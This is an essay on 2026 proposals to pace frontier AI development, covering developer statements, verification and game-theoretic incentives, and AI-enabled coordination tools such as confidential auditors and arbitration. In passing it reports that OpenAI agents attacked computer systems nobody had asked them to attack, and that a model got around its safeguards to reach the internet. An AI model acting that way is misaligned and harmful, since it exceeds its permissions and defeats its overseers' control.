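In 2026 the leading AI developers said they wanted AI to advance more slowly. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project) calls this "pacing", which means controlling when developers may build AIs above a certain capability level. It quotes an open letter whose signatories asked governments to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which suggests they didn't think the tools were ready. In September, a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) asked the developers to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify.

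On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Amodei's essay gives two reasons for concern. AI has begun to speed up the development of better AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, so in that case the danger came from agents that cooperated too well.

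Amodei proposed that each company give independent evaluators the same access as its employees, and committed Anthropic to doing this even if the others did not. He called it the key step in making it possible to verify promises to slow down. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, though some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. He wanted talks with authoritarian governments too, though their compliance would be hard to check.

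Both companies went further on 30 November. *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, in Business Standard, reported that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable successors. OpenAI called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and for common standards so that careful companies don't fall behind careless ones.

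Promises like these are hard for rivals to check. The fishers of Alanya could see each other's boats, but a company can't see what its competitors are doing with their computers. A very large training run uses so much hardware and electricity that outsiders might detect it. Small experiments are much easier to hide, and Anthropic has not stopped its own. The UA.News article *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei expects these experiments to make up for part of the delay. To verify the 14-day wait, an evaluator would have to know that the model exists and what the company's researchers are using it for.

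A company may not know whether it is keeping its promise. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. A developer in that position could break an agreement it wanted to keep, and this kind of error would remain even if all developers had the same goal.

### Is it really so hard?

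Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, doubts that these obstacles are so great. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), Grace points out that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Amodei have all described AI as a huge risk while racing to build it. They are rich, powerful and very capable. Grace asks whether, if they met and decided to pause together, they would really be unable to win over the other people they needed or find a way to verify the pause. Grace asks much the same about China, suggesting that its leader might care about dangers to his own country or want something the four could offer.

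Grace published this in April, and by September the companies had publicly agreed on the general aim within a day. That supports the view that people had exaggerated at least part of the problem. But Grace doesn't explain how verification would work, and agreeing that everyone should slow down is easier than agreeing on how much. In early December the companies were still announcing separate measures, and Amodei was arguing that only a law could ensure widespread compliance.

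Another explanation is that the companies don't want the same thing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In the newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest can't be aligned. Anthropic sold the shares in November and raised $81.3 billion.

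David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, is more suspicious and accuses Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would burden smaller rivals. The Korean outlet OhmyNews reports in *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* that Sacks says Anthropic wants the rules to cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, although the leading models use about a hundred times as many. It also notes that Amodei's second essay appeared as Google was catching up. None of this proves that the concern about safety is insincere, since a company can believe in a rule and also profit from it.

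We can separate the two explanations by asking what each company would do if it knew for certain that its rivals had slowed down. If it would slow down too, the problem is a lack of information, but if it would speed up to get ahead, its preferences differ from theirs.

The payoffs from the earlier arms race show why this matters. Each side got 3 if both held back and 1 if both raced. A side that raced alone got 4 and left the other with 0. Proof that a rival is holding back doesn't help here, because a side would still get 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back. But if a side that raced alone got only 2, each side would hold back once it was more than 50% sure that the other would, so good verification could solve the whole problem.

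If racing alone has a payoff of 4, evaluators need to be backed by penalties. If they catch half of all violations, the penalty for each one caught must exceed 2 to make holding back the better choice. Amodei compares evaluators to bank supervisors, and this result supports Karpf's objection that supervisors are effective because the government can punish the bank. Evaluators without that backing could still help if a bad report made rivals stop holding back, since the cheater would then lose the benefits of the agreement.

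The companies' statements suggest that their preferences differ at least partly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, and says that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first. Amodei also thinks a company can do more to raise the industry's safety standards if it is in the lead. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this means racing towards superintelligence to set an example, which encourages everyone else to race too. If each company cares that much about who is ahead, the case is weak evidence about whether actors with identical goals would drift. It does show that actors who agree on a broad aim can have trouble keeping to it when they can't see what the others are doing.

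### Tools for coordination and their dangers

AI might also make agreements easier to reach and keep. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, by the research organisation Forethought, proposes several tools that AI could make possible fairly soon. Forethought thinks better coordination may be close to necessary for a safe transition to more powerful AI.

Confidential monitoring is the tool most directly relevant to pacing. Two companies would jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it should answer, such as whether either has trained a model above some limit. The auditor would examine each company's private records and ask for anything that seemed missing. It would then report its conclusions to both companies, along with how confident it was that nobody had misled it, and delete the records. Each company would learn whether the other had kept its promise without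 learning the other's trade secrets.

Forethought regards this as one of the hardest tools to build, because an auditor for important agreements would have to be extremely reliable. It might have to tell whether the records it was given were real or part of an elaborate fake. Suppose 10 of 100 companies break an agreement, and a fairly accurate auditor catches nine of them but wrongly accuses 5% of the other 90. About a third of its accusations would be false, and a false accusation could be enough to restart a race.

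The second tool, background networking, would address Wentworth's problem of finding the right person. Each user would have an AI helper that kept a private profile of what the user wanted and could offer. The helpers would search for promising matches, revealing only enough to show whether a meeting was worthwhile. A helper could introduce a biologist to an econometrician before either knew that the other's field was useful. Forethought thinks current systems could do a basic version of this, and that people would pay for it.

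Privacy is the main difficulty, because governments and companies could use the profiles for surveillance if they are too easy to see. But criminals could use completely private profiles to find partners. Forethought suggests controlling who can see which information, but isn't sure how best to do this.

Cheap arbitration would help when people disagree about whether somebody has broken a deal. An AI would read the agreement, confirm with both sides what it meant, collect evidence and decide. It could release money the parties had set aside, and either side could pay for an appeal, eventually to a person or a court. Suppose a deal is worth $1,000 to each side but has a 10% chance of leading to a dispute that would cost each of them $15,000. The expected loss is $1,500, so the deal isn't worth making. If arbitration cut the cost of a dispute to $500 each, the expected loss would fall to $50.

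AI systems can already do simple versions of this. They are much worse at weighing conflicting evidence about physical events, and people will need strong reasons to believe an arbitrator is neutral before they let it decide anything important. In a pacing agreement, the arbitrator might have to decide whether a "small experiment" was really part of a forbidden training run, which is a hard technical judgement as well as a legal one.

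All these tools also help people who shouldn't be coordinating. Forethought warns that companies could use them to fix prices, and small groups could use them to commit crimes or plan coups. Confidential tools are especially risky because they keep outsiders from seeing what a group has agreed to do. Wealthy people and companies might get the best tools first.

A safety agreement can be hard to distinguish from a cartel. If four AI companies agree to train fewer models, the public may be safer, but customers will have fewer products to choose from and may pay more. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the AI companies' request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. An auditor that checked only whether the companies had kept their agreement would not protect the public from a cartel, because it would be helping the companies enforce the agreement.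 Somebody would have to represent the public when the companies wrote the auditor's questions.

Forethought responds that somebody will probably build these tools anyway, so it is better for careful people to start early and choose the safer versions. It also expects the rest of society to use the tools to organise against abuses. That may work for tools that everyone can use and inspect, but it is less likely to work for confidential ones, since people can't organise against an agreement they don't know about.

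Relying on copies of one successful auditor would also be risky, because they would probably all miss the same violations. The more people trusted the auditor's reports, the less likely anyone would be to check for violations themselves.
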